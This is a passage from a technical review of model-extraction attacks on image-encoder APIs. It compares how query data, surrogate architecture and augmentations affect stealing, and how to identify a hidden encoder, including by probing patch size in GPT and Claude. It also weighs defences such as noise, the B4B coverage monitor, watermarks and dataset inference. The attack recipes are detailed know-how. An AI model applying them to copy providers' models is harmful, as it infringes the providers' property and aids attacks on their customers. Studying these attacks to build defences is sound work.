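A copy trained by querying with traffic signs scored almost eight points lower on traffic signs than one trained by querying with Tiny ImageNet. Querying with house numbers gave the worst result even on house numbers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of Tiny ImageNet, which brings out more of what the target has learned. A set of 2,500 traffic signs repeats the same few shapes and colours, so the attacker learns little from most of the queries.

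The table also shows that house numbers were the worst queries for SVHN. This counts against the explanation, given by both Liu's and Wu's groups, that results on SVHN are good because house numbers resemble ImageNet pictures. If resemblance to the queries were the main reason, house numbers should have been the best queries for SVHN.

This pattern may be exaggerated because Wu and colleagues kept the version of each surrogate that did best on CIFAR-10, which isn't necessarily the one that was best at signs or digits. In the experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, house numbers had a small advantage on their own task. With InfoNCE, 10,000 house-number images gave 73.1% accuracy on SVHN, while 9,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 69.6%.

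Their attacks on the ImageNet encoder gave mixed results too. With squared error, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced a surrogate with 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for ImageNet training images. With InfoNCE, the ImageNet images did better by 3.4 points.

An attacker would probably do best with a broad collection of photographs plus some from their own task. They can check whether these pictures cover the task well enough without knowing anything about the provider's data. They could hold out 500 task pictures from training, send them to the service, and measure how far the surrogate's embeddings are from the returned ones. If the error is much larger than on new pictures from the general collection, they need more training pictures like those 500.

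### Specialist encoders and generated pictures

Not knowing the training data should hinder an attacker most when the provider trained the encoder on pictures unlike those in ordinary collections, such as medical scans or satellite images. The four groups' results give only indirect evidence about this case, because their query pictures showed everyday objects, house numbers, traffic signs and clothes. Queries with house numbers eventually allowed an attacker to copy much of what an encoder had learned about animals, but both kinds of picture are ordinary colour photographs. Telling a benign shadow on an X-ray from a malignant one may depend on features that ordinary photographs never activate strongly enough for a surrogate to learn.

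A convincing test would start with an encoder trained on chest X-rays. One attacker would query it with ImageNet photographs, another with X-rays from a public collection, and a third with scans from the provider's own hospitals. The experimenter would then score all three copies on a diagnosis task, because a traffic-sign task would not measure the knowledge that makes this encoder worth stealing.

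An attacker who can't obtain real scans might use an image generator to make artificial ones. These wouldn't need correct diagnoses, since the target encoder would supply the embeddings. Some details could be medically implausible, as long as the images contained the textures and shapes the encoder responds to. But a generator that had seen few X-rays might leave out rare signs of disease, which would make the copy least reliable for the patients whose diagnosis matters most.

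## What the attacker knows about the architecture and training method

After collecting images, an attacker has to choose a network for the surrogate and a way to train it. The attacker could base these choices on any knowledge of the target's architecture (the type, number and size of its layers), the self-supervised algorithm the provider used, such as SimCLR or MoCo, and the augmentations the provider applied to the training images.

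The published attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Sha and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows the architecture, and test other cases separately. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know it and advise choosing a powerful network. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows none of the three facts, but in their main experiments the attacker's surrogate happens to have the same architecture as the target, ResNet-18.

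The theft from Clarifai is the most realistic case, because Liu and colleagues knew neither the architecture nor the training method and used a ResNet-34. Platforms commonly keep such details secret. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* that platforms hide the training settings even from customers who supply the data for their own classifiers.

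### Surrogates with a different architecture

Sha and colleagues used Cont-Steal to copy four ResNet-18 encoders, each trained with a different algorithm, into five kinds of network. The table gives agreement with the target on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate | SimCLR target | MoCo target | BYOL target | SimSiam target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (same as target) | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
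| ResNet-50 | 0.844 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.791 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.839 | 0.812 |

The larger ResNet-50 always gave a slightly better copy than the target's own architecture. Accuracy shows a similar pattern. Against the SimCLR target, it ranged from 0.811 for MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, to 0.842 for ResNet-34.

Sha and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV2 did worse because their structure differs more from a ResNet-18's. But all four targets have the same structure, so this difference should lower accuracy by about the same amount against each one. DenseNet-161 lost nothing against the BYOL target and 6.5 points against the SimSiam one. Small size can't be the reason either, since DenseNet-161 has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-18. The training settings may have suited ResNets better.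 Some of the variation is probably noise, since what appears to be the same attack on the SimCLR target, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, has an accuracy of 0.839 in this experiment and 0.854 elsewhere in the paper.

Liu and colleagues always used a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and varied the target. These are the results on traffic signs for targets trained on CIFAR-10.

| Target architecture | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
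|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.58% | 76.76% |
| DenseNet-121 | 59.78% | 61.69% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 45.60% | 49.79% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 42.68% | 48.52% |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.75% | 47.26% |
| VGG-19 | 26.88% | 41.69% |

They repeated the test with targets trained on STL10 and Food101. The surrogate was at most 1.6 points behind the target in all 21 comparisons.

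This evidence is weaker than it seems because the attacker's own encoder, trained without queries, reached 71.40% on this task. The last five targets in the table were therefore not worth stealing, and only the two ResNets test the attack. The VGG-19 result would also be poor for reconnaissance, since the accuracy gap alone implies that the surrogate and the target disagree on almost 15% of the pictures. The surrogate seems to have gained accuracy from its own architecture rather than from the target.

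Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate against four other architectures. It kept at least 97% of the target's accuracy on handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers. On traffic signs, it fell between 2.0 and 9.9 points short, and the worst case was a MobileNetV2 target, which is smaller than the surrogate. When the target was also a ResNet-18, the copy's accuracy on signs was a point higher than the target's if the target was pre-trained on CIFAR-10, but 6.8 points lower if it was pre-trained on STL10. Matching the architecture therefore doesn't guarantee a good copy on traffic signs, the hardest of these tasks.

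### Why the structure matters little and the size still counts

The attacker's loss compares only the outputs of the two networks. It doesn't matter how the surrogate arrives at an embedding, so any network that can compute nearly the same function will do. To see what knowledge of the architecture adds, let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the average squared distance between the embeddings of an encoder $f$ and those of the target. If $f^*$ is the best encoder that the surrogate's architecture could produce with any choice of weights, then

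$$\mathcal{E}(f_s) = \mathcal{E}(f^*) + \big[\mathcal{E}(f_s) - \mathcal{E}(f^*)\big]$$

$\mathcal{E}(f^*)$ is the lowest error the architecture allows. The bracket is the extra error from too few queries or imperfect training. An attacker who uses the target's architecture knows that $\mathcal{E}(f^*)$ is zero, because the target's own weights are one possible choice. A large network of another type can usually make $\mathcal{E}(f^*)$ small.

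With 2,500 images, the bracket is probably by far the larger of the two, which would explain why the architecture made so little difference in these tests. An attacker with millions of queries could shrink the bracket, and the limit of a small surrogate would then become more noticeable. Liu and colleagues say that a surrogate less powerful than its target, such as a MobileNetV2 copying a ResNet-34, is also less accurate, but they give no figures.

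The length of the embedding creates a more concrete limit. A ResNet-18 normally ends in 512 numbers. To copy an encoder that returns 2,048, the attacker could add a linear layer that converts one length to the other, but the surrogate's embeddings would then vary in at most 512 independent directions. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the target's embeddings along their $j$-th most variable direction. However long the attacker trains,

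$$\mathcal{E}(f_s) \ge \sum_{j=513}^{2048} \lambda_j$$

A wider surrogate or an extra nonlinear layer avoids this limit. The limit may also do little harm if the downstream task doesn't depend on the lost directions. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 copy of Google's encoder, which outputs 2,048 numbers, still did well on four fairly easy tasks.

### The training algorithm and the augmentations

Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker doesn't need to know the provider's training algorithm because StolenEncoder never runs it. They tested this on three pairs of encoders. The encoders in each pair were trained on the same images, one with SimCLR and the other with MoCo. On traffic signs, the copies of the SimCLR encoders were 0.4 to 1.6 points less accurate than their targets. The copies of the MoCo encoders ranged from 1.1 points less accurate to 3.1 points more accurate.

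The Cont-Steal results extend this to BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negatives. Cont-Steal's loss depends on negatives, yet its ResNet-18 surrogates copied these two encoders slightly better than they copied the SimCLR encoder, so the attacker's loss doesn't have to resemble the provider's.

All four algorithms, however, produce encoders that give similar feature vectors to altered versions of the same picture, and StolenEncoder relies on this. An attacker can check whether a target does this by sending it a few pictures along with altered versions, which is easier than finding out which algorithm the provider used.

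In StolenEncoder, Liu and colleagues also tried all 16 combinations of four augmentations: cropping, flipping, changing the colours and turning the picture grey. The target encoder had been trained with all four.

| Attacker's augmentations | Surrogate accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|
| None | 51.50% |
| Cropping and grey | 71.47% |
| Cropping only | 74.82% |
| Flipping only | 76.86% |
| Colour changes only | 78.47% |
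| All four, as for the target | 78.97% |
| Flipping, colour changes and grey (default) | 79.43% |
| Cropping, flipping and colour changes | 79.94% |

Copying the provider's exact recipe brought no advantage. A bad choice of augmentations could still hurt the attack, since cropping and grey together did no better than the encoder trained without queries. Adding cropping to one or more other augmentations lowered accuracy in five cases out of seven, probably because a crop can remove the object from the picture while the stored embedding still describes the whole picture.

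Every combination in this test came from the target's own list, so the test can't show whether unrelated augmentations would work. The attack on CLIP is better evidence, because OpenAI trained CLIP with cropping alone and Liu and colleagues used the other three augmentations, but the copy kept at least 93% of CLIP's accuracy.

### ViT, CLIP and MAE

Most of these experiments used small convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and ResNet-34, which has about 21 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left open how to adapt their attack to much larger transformers, which many newer encoders use.

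The closest test is Sha and colleagues' attack on three encoders available online. Averaged over four sets of query images, agreement was 0.887 for ViT, 0.821 for CLIP and 0.596 for MAE. The targets were almost equally accurate, so MAE was not simply a worse encoder. MAE is also a vision transformer, which suggests that an encoder's training method can affect how easy it is to copy more than its type of architecture does. But the encoders may also differ in size and training data, and the paper doesn't give the surrogates' architectures.

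Cont-Steal may have done worst on MAE because MAE's training didn't reward similar embeddings for altered versions of a picture. By matching different views, Cont-Steal teaches the surrogate to ignore differences that MAE may preserve. But the conventional attack, which uses no altered views, also did worst on MAE, averaging 0.455, compared with 0.622 for ViT and 0.602 for CLIP. Cont-Steal improved on these averages by 0.141 for MAE, 0.265 for ViT and 0.219 for CLIP. The altered views may therefore explain why Cont-Steal helped less with MAE, but not why MAE was already hard to copy without them.

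MAE's embeddings may also separate the classes by smaller distances. If cats and dogs differ by 0.2 along the direction that a classifier uses, a copying error of just over 0.1 can make the classifier mistake one for the other, but the same error would be harmless if they differed by 2. Sha and colleagues didn't measure these distances.

### Finding out which encoder a service uses

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the target is can get some clues from its embeddings. An embedding's length can distinguish a standard ResNet-50 from CLIP's modified version, but not a ResNet-18 from a ResNet-34, and the length reveals little when customers can choose it. A standard ResNet's embedding contains no negative numbers, because the network's last step averages the outputs of ReLU units. Cohere's published sample embedding begins with a negative number, so it can't be the unmodified output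 of such a network.

If the attacker suspects that a service is reselling a public encoder, they can send the service one picture and run the same picture through the public version. A match across hundreds of decimal numbers would confirm the suspicion. The attacker could then download the public encoder instead of training a surrogate.

Identifying the encoder is harder when the attacker sees only the labels from a customer's classifier built on it. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed an attack for this case in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*. The attacker needs a list of candidate encoders that they can query.

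They first choose ten ordinary photographs. For each photograph $x$ and each candidate $f_i$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the resulting picture $x'$ makes

$$\lVert f_i(x') - f_i(x) \rVert^2$$

small. The altered noise doesn't look like the photograph, and other encoders usually give the two pictures different embeddings. The attacker then sends both to the customer's service. If the service uses $f_i$, it should tend to give them the same answer. The attacker makes five noise pictures per photograph and scores each candidate by how similar the service's answers are.

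To decide whether one score stands out, Fu and colleagues subtract the average of all the scores from each score and divide by the standard deviation. They name a candidate if its result is the only one above 1.7. With $N$ candidates, the result can't exceed $(N-1)/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1.5 for four candidates and 1.79 for five, so they can't name a candidate when there are fewer than five.

The team tested the attack with six encoders from Hugging Face, an online collection of models. It identified the hidden encoder in most services and never gave a wrong match, even when the right encoder was missing from the list of candidates. It also worked on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

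The attacker needs a million queries per candidate to estimate gradients from its embeddings. Fu and colleagues put the cost at no more than $100 per candidate. An attacker who can download the candidate can compute the gradients directly for free. The customer's service receives only 310 queries for six candidates (50 noise pictures for each, plus the ten photographs), so the customer might easily overlook the attack.

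Once they knew the encoder, Fu and colleagues could copy the customer's classifier with 2 to 20 times the accuracy and fidelity. The larger figure reflects a low baseline as much as the attack, because a score can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or less. Identifying the encoder could still be very useful to the seller in the marketplace example, who has to know which encoder service the marketplace uses before copying its encoder.

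*Embedding Inference Attack* applies a similar idea to text search. The attacker sees only which documents the search returns, not their order or scores. They run the same query through each candidate model on the same public documents and rule out any model that returns a different set. The queries can be random strings or instructions such as "Short answer only". A similar attack on image search seems possible if the attacker has the collection of pictures being searched.

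Both attacks can only pick an encoder from a list, so they would fail on a private encoder that the attacker can't query anywhere else. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) recovers some details without a list. It studies models that answer questions about pictures. Most of these models first cut a picture into square patches. The attacker asks the model to count the cells in a coloured six-by-six grid and repeats the question with different cell sizes. When the cell size is a multiple of the patch size, every cell edge falls between two patches, so no patch contains an edge, and the model often miscounts. If the errors recur each time the cell size grows by 14 pixels, the patches are 14 pixels wide.

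Many models resize pictures first, which hides this pattern. Hu and colleagues restore it by placing the grid in the corner of a black canvas of width $L$. If the model shrinks or enlarges the canvas to width $S$ and uses patches of width $P$, the errors recur every

$$T = \frac{PL}{S}$$

pixels. On a canvas 896 pixels wide, errors every 28 pixels mean that $S/P$ is 32. This fits patches of 14 pixels in a 448-pixel picture, but also patches of 16 in a 512-pixel one. To choose between them, the attacker resizes test pictures to each width before sending them and checks which version more often gets the same answer as the original.

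Hu and colleagues report that the method worked on open Qwen-VL models and on versions of GPT and Claude. Outsiders can't check the results for the closed models against published specifications. The method should be easier to use on an embedding service, where an attacker could move an edge one pixel at a time and see how the embedding changes, but Hu and colleagues worked only with text answers.

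Knowing the patch size and how images are resized helps an attacker prepare adversarial examples that still work after resizing and patching, but it doesn't show how many layers the encoder has or which algorithm trained it. Liu and colleagues listed stealing an encoder's architecture as future work in 2022. Identifying a known encoder or measuring patch size does not recover the architecture of a private encoder.

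## What the provider can do: altered answers, monitoring and proof of copying

The attacks described so far succeeded against a provider that returned its encoder's exact output, didn't check how customers used their accounts, and couldn't recognise a copy of its encoder. A provider can instead alter the embeddings before sending them, monitor how varied each account's images are, or prepare evidence that would later prove copying.

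### Altering the embeddings

Liu and colleagues tested three alterations that other researchers had designed for classifiers. The provider can keep only an embedding's largest values (as described earlier), round every number, or poison the embedding by adding a change calculated to spoil a surrogate's training. The table gives accuracy on traffic signs for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The customer's classifier is trained on altered embeddings and also receives them in use.

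| Alteration | Customer's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| Rounding to two decimals | 80.50% | 79.08% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 72.87% | 77.05% |
| Keeping the 50 largest of 512 values | 72.57% | 74.48% |
| Keeping the 10 largest | 56.59% | 61.39% |
| Poison of length up to 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% |
| Poison of length up to 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% |

Rounding to one decimal lowered customers' results by almost eight points and the attacker's by only about two, so the attacker ended up with a better encoder than the service was selling.

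Random noise gave an even more lopsided result, hurting the target more than the surrogate. Sha and colleagues added it to the embeddings of a SimCLR encoder, using STL10 for both the theft and the downstream task. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 10, the accuracy of the Cont-Steal surrogate fell from 0.729 to 0.410, while the target's fell from 0.734 to 0.098, no better than guessing among ten classes. They also tried rounding the embeddings, which barely affected the target or the surrogate, and keeping only the largest values, which hurt the attack most but also seriously damaged the target's performance.

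The thief suffers less because training averages the noise away. Let $t$ be the target's true embedding of an image, $s$ the surrogate's, and $\eta$ noise that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $m$ numbers. For an attacker who uses squared error, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - (t + \eta) \rVert^2 = \lVert s - t \rVert^2 + m\sigma^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the best surrogate is the same as it would be without noise. The attacker only needs more embeddings to find it. A customer's classifier can also average out the noise during training, but afterwards it has to classify each new photograph from one noisy embedding.

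In the dog-and-truck example, the dog at $(3, 1)$ scores 2, and the classifier labels it correctly if the score is positive. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number in the embedding makes the classifier mislabel the dog about 8% of the time. At a standard deviation of 10, the error rate is 44%. But if a surrogate learns the average of 10,000 embeddings with that much noise, the remaining noise in each number has a standard deviation of 0.1.

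Noise worked better for the provider in other experiments. In a simple test by Dziedzic and colleagues, it lowered a surrogate's performance by up to 10% and honest customers' by 1% to 2%, though the attacker did not try to adapt. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the embeddings of an ImageNet encoder. Customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.41% to 65.11%, and the surrogate's from 65.2% to 36.32%. The results are hard to compare because the effect of a given amount of noise depends on the size of the embedding values, which can differ a thousandfold between encoders. In both tests with heavy noise, however, the levels that seriously degraded the surrogate also badly degraded the service for customers.

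Liu and colleagues judge poisoning insufficient, although one row of the table is more favourable. In that row, with a change of length up to 3, customers lost nothing, while the surrogate did no better than the encoder trained on as many images without queries. The results for the other two encoders support their judgement. At the same strength, customers scored 73.59% and the attacker 73.70% with the STL10 encoder, and 74.11% and 72.79% with the Food101 encoder. The test also favoured the provider. A provider needs a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate to calculate the poison, and the test let it train one with the attacker's exact settings.

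Ren and colleagues cite a large fall in a surrogate's accuracy as evidence for such defences. That fall comes from a test with the strongest poison, in which customers' accuracy also fell, from 79.69% to 49.49%.

### Why customers and thieves need the same information

A classifier service can distort its probabilities and still return the right label, which may be all the customer wants. An encoder service returns an embedding, and no one part of it would serve every customer if the rest were distorted. The attacker wants all the information in the embedding, while a customer sorting machine parts into ten classes can do without most of it. But a customer sorting X-rays will need different information, so the provider can't remove any without risking harm to some customer.

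Dziedzic and colleagues describe the same difficulty with poisoning. The provider would have to find a change that disrupts the training of an encoder without harming the training of classifiers whose labels it never sees. It could ask each customer to declare a task in advance, but would then give up much of what makes an encoder worth selling.

In most of these tests, the attacker also treated the altered embeddings as genuine. Ren and colleagues report that their add-on, BESA, raised the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63% against altered embeddings, including embeddings altered in several ways at once. An attacker who expects a defence could therefore probably train more accurate surrogates than those in the table.

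### Monitoring how much an account has seen

A provider might instead look for suspicious accounts and leave ordinary customers' embeddings unaltered. Methods that detect the theft of classifiers look for unusual queries, but Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an encoder has to accept a very wide range of images, and a thief can send ordinary photographs. One sign of theft is an account that sends several altered versions of the same picture. The researchers found that a provider could recognise such versions fairly well by comparing the projection head's outputs, which is a reason to keep the head after training. This check could expose Cont-Steal or RDA, but not StolenEncoder, which sends each image once.

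Dubiński and colleagues propose B4B, a defence that measures how much of the embedding space an account's queries have covered and adds more noise to the embeddings it returns as the coverage grows. They reason that a customer with one task sends similar images, whose embeddings lie close together, while a thief needs embeddings from all over the space.

To measure coverage, the provider sorts embeddings into 4,096 buckets with a hashing method that tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. If $c$ is the share of buckets an account has reached, the standard deviation of the noise is

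$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

$\beta$ is the coverage the provider considers too large, $\alpha$ is roughly the noise it wants to add at that point, and $\lambda$ keeps the noise small until then. Dubiński and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, which makes the noise grow tenfold each time an account reaches another 13% of the buckets. The noise is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. Queries from each of their four test tasks covered less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, whereas ImageNet pictures covered 80% after about 100,000.

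A thief could try to stay below the limit by spreading the queries over several accounts. To prevent this, B4B also transforms the embeddings differently for each account, for example by rotating them, stretching them or shuffling their numbers. A customer's own classifier adapts to the transformation, just as it would to a rotated surrogate. A thief with two accounts gets two sets of embeddings that don't match and has to use some queries to align them.

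The table shows how B4B affected downstream accuracy when Dubiński and colleagues used it to protect an ImageNet encoder.

| User | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, B4B | SVHN, no defence | SVHN, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.41% | 90.24% | 75.47% | 74.96% |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet pictures | 65.2% | 35.7% | 63.1% | 19.7% |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet pictures | 68.1% | 12.0% | 61.5% | 20.0% |
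| Thief, 100,000 web pictures | 64.9% | 41.0% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
| Thief, two accounts with 50,000 ImageNet pictures each | not tested | 39.6% | not tested | 23.4% |

This is a much better trade-off than fixed noise offers, because honest customers lose at most half a point of accuracy while the thief's copies become nearly useless. On CIFAR-10, even the encoder trained only on house numbers scored 57.5%, higher than any surrogate of the defended encoder in the table. Splitting 100,000 queries over six accounts instead of two lowered the thief's accuracy further, to 26.6%. With ten accounts, no queries remained for training, but only because the experiment was designed so that the thief uses 10,000 queries per account on alignment.

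The tests began at 50,000 queries, and B4B offers less protection against small attacks. An account that sends 2,500 images can reach at most 2,500 of the 4,096 buckets, or 61%, which keeps the noise below 0.04 with the team's settings. Attacks of that size were enough to copy the CIFAR-10 encoders of Liu and colleagues. A provider can lower the limit, $\beta$, but when Dubiński and colleagues set it to 30%, the honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 88.1%.

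### What B4B assumes about honest customers

B4B protects customers who have one narrow task, as all the honest customers in the experiments did. Customers with broader needs could cover as much of the embedding space as a thief. They include an online marketplace that embeds photographs of many kinds of goods, a photo library that offers image search, or a company with many classifiers, and they may well be the provider's largest customers. Coverage also depends on how fine the distinctions between images are. Pictures of 118 dog breeds filled more buckets than CIFAR-10 did, though fewer than all of ImageNet.

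At 80% coverage, the marketplace would receive embeddings with noise at a standard deviation of 1. Dubiński and colleagues say that accuracy on their four tasks falls to the level of guessing at a standard deviation of about 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with their fixed-noise test, in which customers kept 65.11% accuracy at a standard deviation of 10. Perhaps one experiment trained its classifiers on noisy embeddings and the other on clean ones. The harm to honest customers with broad queries is therefore uncertain, and the provider would have to measure it for its own encoder.

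The defence also takes away the repeatable embeddings that customers rely on. As the marketplace's coverage grows, the same photograph gets a noisier embedding in December than in January, so searches of older embeddings become less accurate. Two departments with separate accounts couldn't compare their embeddings at all. Ren and colleagues object more generally that anomalous queries are hard to define in practice.

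Some of this harm comes from using noise as the penalty. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead charge more for queries as coverage grows, make the user wait, or require the user's computer to solve a puzzle before it gets the embedding. A higher price would at least leave the marketplace with usable embeddings, but it would deter thieves only if it exceeded what the copy is worth to them. From three cents per thousand images, it would have to rise a long way.

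### Watermarks

If an attacker steals the encoder despite these defenses, the provider may want to prove that a rival's encoder is a copy so that it can enforce its terms of service. One tool for this is a watermark, a deliberate peculiarity that the provider builds into its encoder and later looks for in the suspected copy.

The BadEncoder trigger that mostly failed to pass from target to surrogate was a watermark of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, Sha and colleagues found that the trigger produced the planned answer 99.8% of the time in the target, 13.0% in the surrogate and 9.5% in a clean encoder with no watermark. On STL10 and Fashion-MNIST, the surrogate's rate was lower than the clean encoder's.

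The exception was SVHN, at 30.3% for the surrogate and 10.3% for the clean encoder. A 20-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of test pictures if there were at least several hundred. But unrelated encoders may differ from one another, so a provider would need to test many clean ones before it could call 30% suspicious.

The Cont-Steal experiment tested BadEncoder's watermark, so it doesn't settle whether watermarks in general fail. It didn't test SSLGuard, which Tianshuo Cong, Xinlei He and Yang Zhang published in 2022 and which Ren and colleagues describe as the first robust watermark for pre-trained encoders. Its designers meant it to survive stealing and later attempts to remove it, such as pruning (deleting some of the network's weights) or fine-tuning (training the copy further). Ren and colleagues are still sceptical of existing watermarks, because a mark unrelated to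 the encoder's normal function can get lost when a thief copies only that function.

Dziedzic and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness by putting the mark into the embedding of every picture. They trained the target together with a small predictor that tells from an embedding whether the picture was rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. The predictor was right about 50% of the time on an independent encoder's embeddings. For a CIFAR-10 target, its accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on the embeddings of a surrogate stolen with 10,000 queries, and 11 points higher with 50,000. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ for the 10,000-query attack.

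They assume that an honestly trained encoder wouldn't carry this information about rotation. That is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues could recover rotation from SimCLR embeddings. But the predictor learned from the target's embeddings, and an independent encoder arranges its embeddings differently, so the predictor would probably fail on it even if the information were there. The test may therefore be detecting the arrangement the surrogate copied from the target. That is still good evidence of copying, but the test could miss a thief who rearranges the embeddings before selling them.

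The provider also has to add a watermark before the theft. To add one to a finished encoder, the provider would have to retrain it, and its customers would have to embed all their images again.

### Dataset inference

A provider that added no watermark can try to prove copying with its private training images instead. An encoder's outputs differ slightly between the images it was trained on and new ones. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) expect a stolen copy to retain this difference.

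The test needs an arbitrator, such as a court's expert, who can see the provider's training images and run the suspect encoder. The arbitrator divides the training images into two parts and fits a statistical model to the suspect's embeddings of one part. The model gives any further embedding $h$ a log-likelihood $\ell(h)$, which is high if $h$ resembles the embeddings it was fitted to. The arbitrator then compares the average over the other part of the training images, $P$, with the average over new images from the same source, $N$:

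$$u_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \ell(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \ell(f(x))$$

If $u_P$ is significantly higher, the arbitrator concludes that the suspect derives from the provider's data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

Dataset inference can work with much fainter traces than membership inference can, because it combines thousands of images. If the two groups differ by $\delta$ standard deviations and contain $n$ images each, the difference divided by its standard error is about $\delta\sqrt{n/2}$. With $\delta = 0.02$, 100 images per group give 0.14, which is indistinguishable from chance, while 20,000 give 2.0, which passes the team's threshold.

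Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues report that the test separated stolen from independent encoders on five image datasets, even when the thief had shuffled or linearly transformed the embeddings. They also found the test's confidence rose as the copies got better. An earlier version, which compared training losses instead of likelihoods, gave a much weaker signal.

A p-value threshold of 0.05 is loose for an accusation of theft, because it would wrongly implicate about one in twenty independent encoders even if the test were otherwise perfect. The new images also have to match the training images very closely. If the provider collected the new images a year later with different cameras, that alone might make an honest rival's encoder respond differently to the two groups.

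The test can't distinguish between a rival who stole the encoder and one who trained on the same images. If the images are private, a positive result is strong evidence of wrongdoing either way, but if they came from the public internet, the rival may have collected them too. Sha and colleagues similarly object that the defence is less practical because open-source encoders usually learn from very large public datasets. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) addresses whether someone has trained an encoder on a particular dataset. This helps dataset owners, but training on someone's dataset is a different offence from copying an encoder through its embeddings. The paper still treats the 2022 test as the most recent method of dataset inference for self-supervised encoders.

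Sha and colleagues also claim that a thief can easily defeat dataset inference by fine-tuning the surrogate for a downstream task. Their evidence is two scores that Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues designed to measure how similar two encoders are. Fine-tuning lowered the surrogate's score based on shared information from 0.412 to 0.17, and its score based on cosine similarity from 0.393 to 0.00. These are close to an independent encoder's scores of 0.11 and 0.00.

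These numbers measure resemblance and don't show whether the ownership test would fail. Failure is plausible, because the test gives more confident results for closer copies. Fine-tuning also adapts the encoder to one task, which suits a thief who wants a single classifier but may spoil a copy meant for sale as a general service.

### Attackers who keep the copy private

Watermarks and dataset inference require a suspect encoder to examine, so they work mainly against a thief who opens a rival service. Someone who steals an encoder for reconnaissance does not need to sell it or show it to anyone. Fine-tuning the copy to escape detection would defeat this attacker's purpose, because the similarity scores suggest that it destroys the copy's resemblance to the original.

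B4B is also better suited to stopping theft than to stopping a seller who wants to fool one marketplace's filter. That seller may need a faithful copy only for pictures like the banned item and the teapot, and an account that submits only those looks like an honest customer's account for a narrow task. The separate transformations don't protect the marketplace from a threat-image attack either. If the seller's transformation $T$ can be reversed, then $T(f_t(x')) = T(f_t(x_t))$ exactly when $f_t(x') = f_t(x_t)$, so a picture that exactly matches the teapot in the seller's version of the embeddings also matches it in the marketplace's. A near match may not carry over, because a transformation that stretches some directions changes which differences look small.

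The effect of altered embeddings on reconnaissance is harder to judge, because the tests report accuracy and not how often the surrogate agrees with the service. If every customer receives rounded embeddings, the marketplace's classifier depends on them too, and the attacker wants to copy the rounded service, including its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues rounded to one decimal, the surrogate's accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher than the service's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 4.2% of the pictures. Rounding, which failed against theft, may therefore have been slightly more effective against reconnaissance.

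None of these measures affects an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on some other network without querying the provider. In the Cont-Steal experiment, such examples worked nearly as well as those prepared on the stolen copy. A provider worried about attacks on its customers may therefore gain more from making its encoder more resistant to adversarial examples than from preventing copying.
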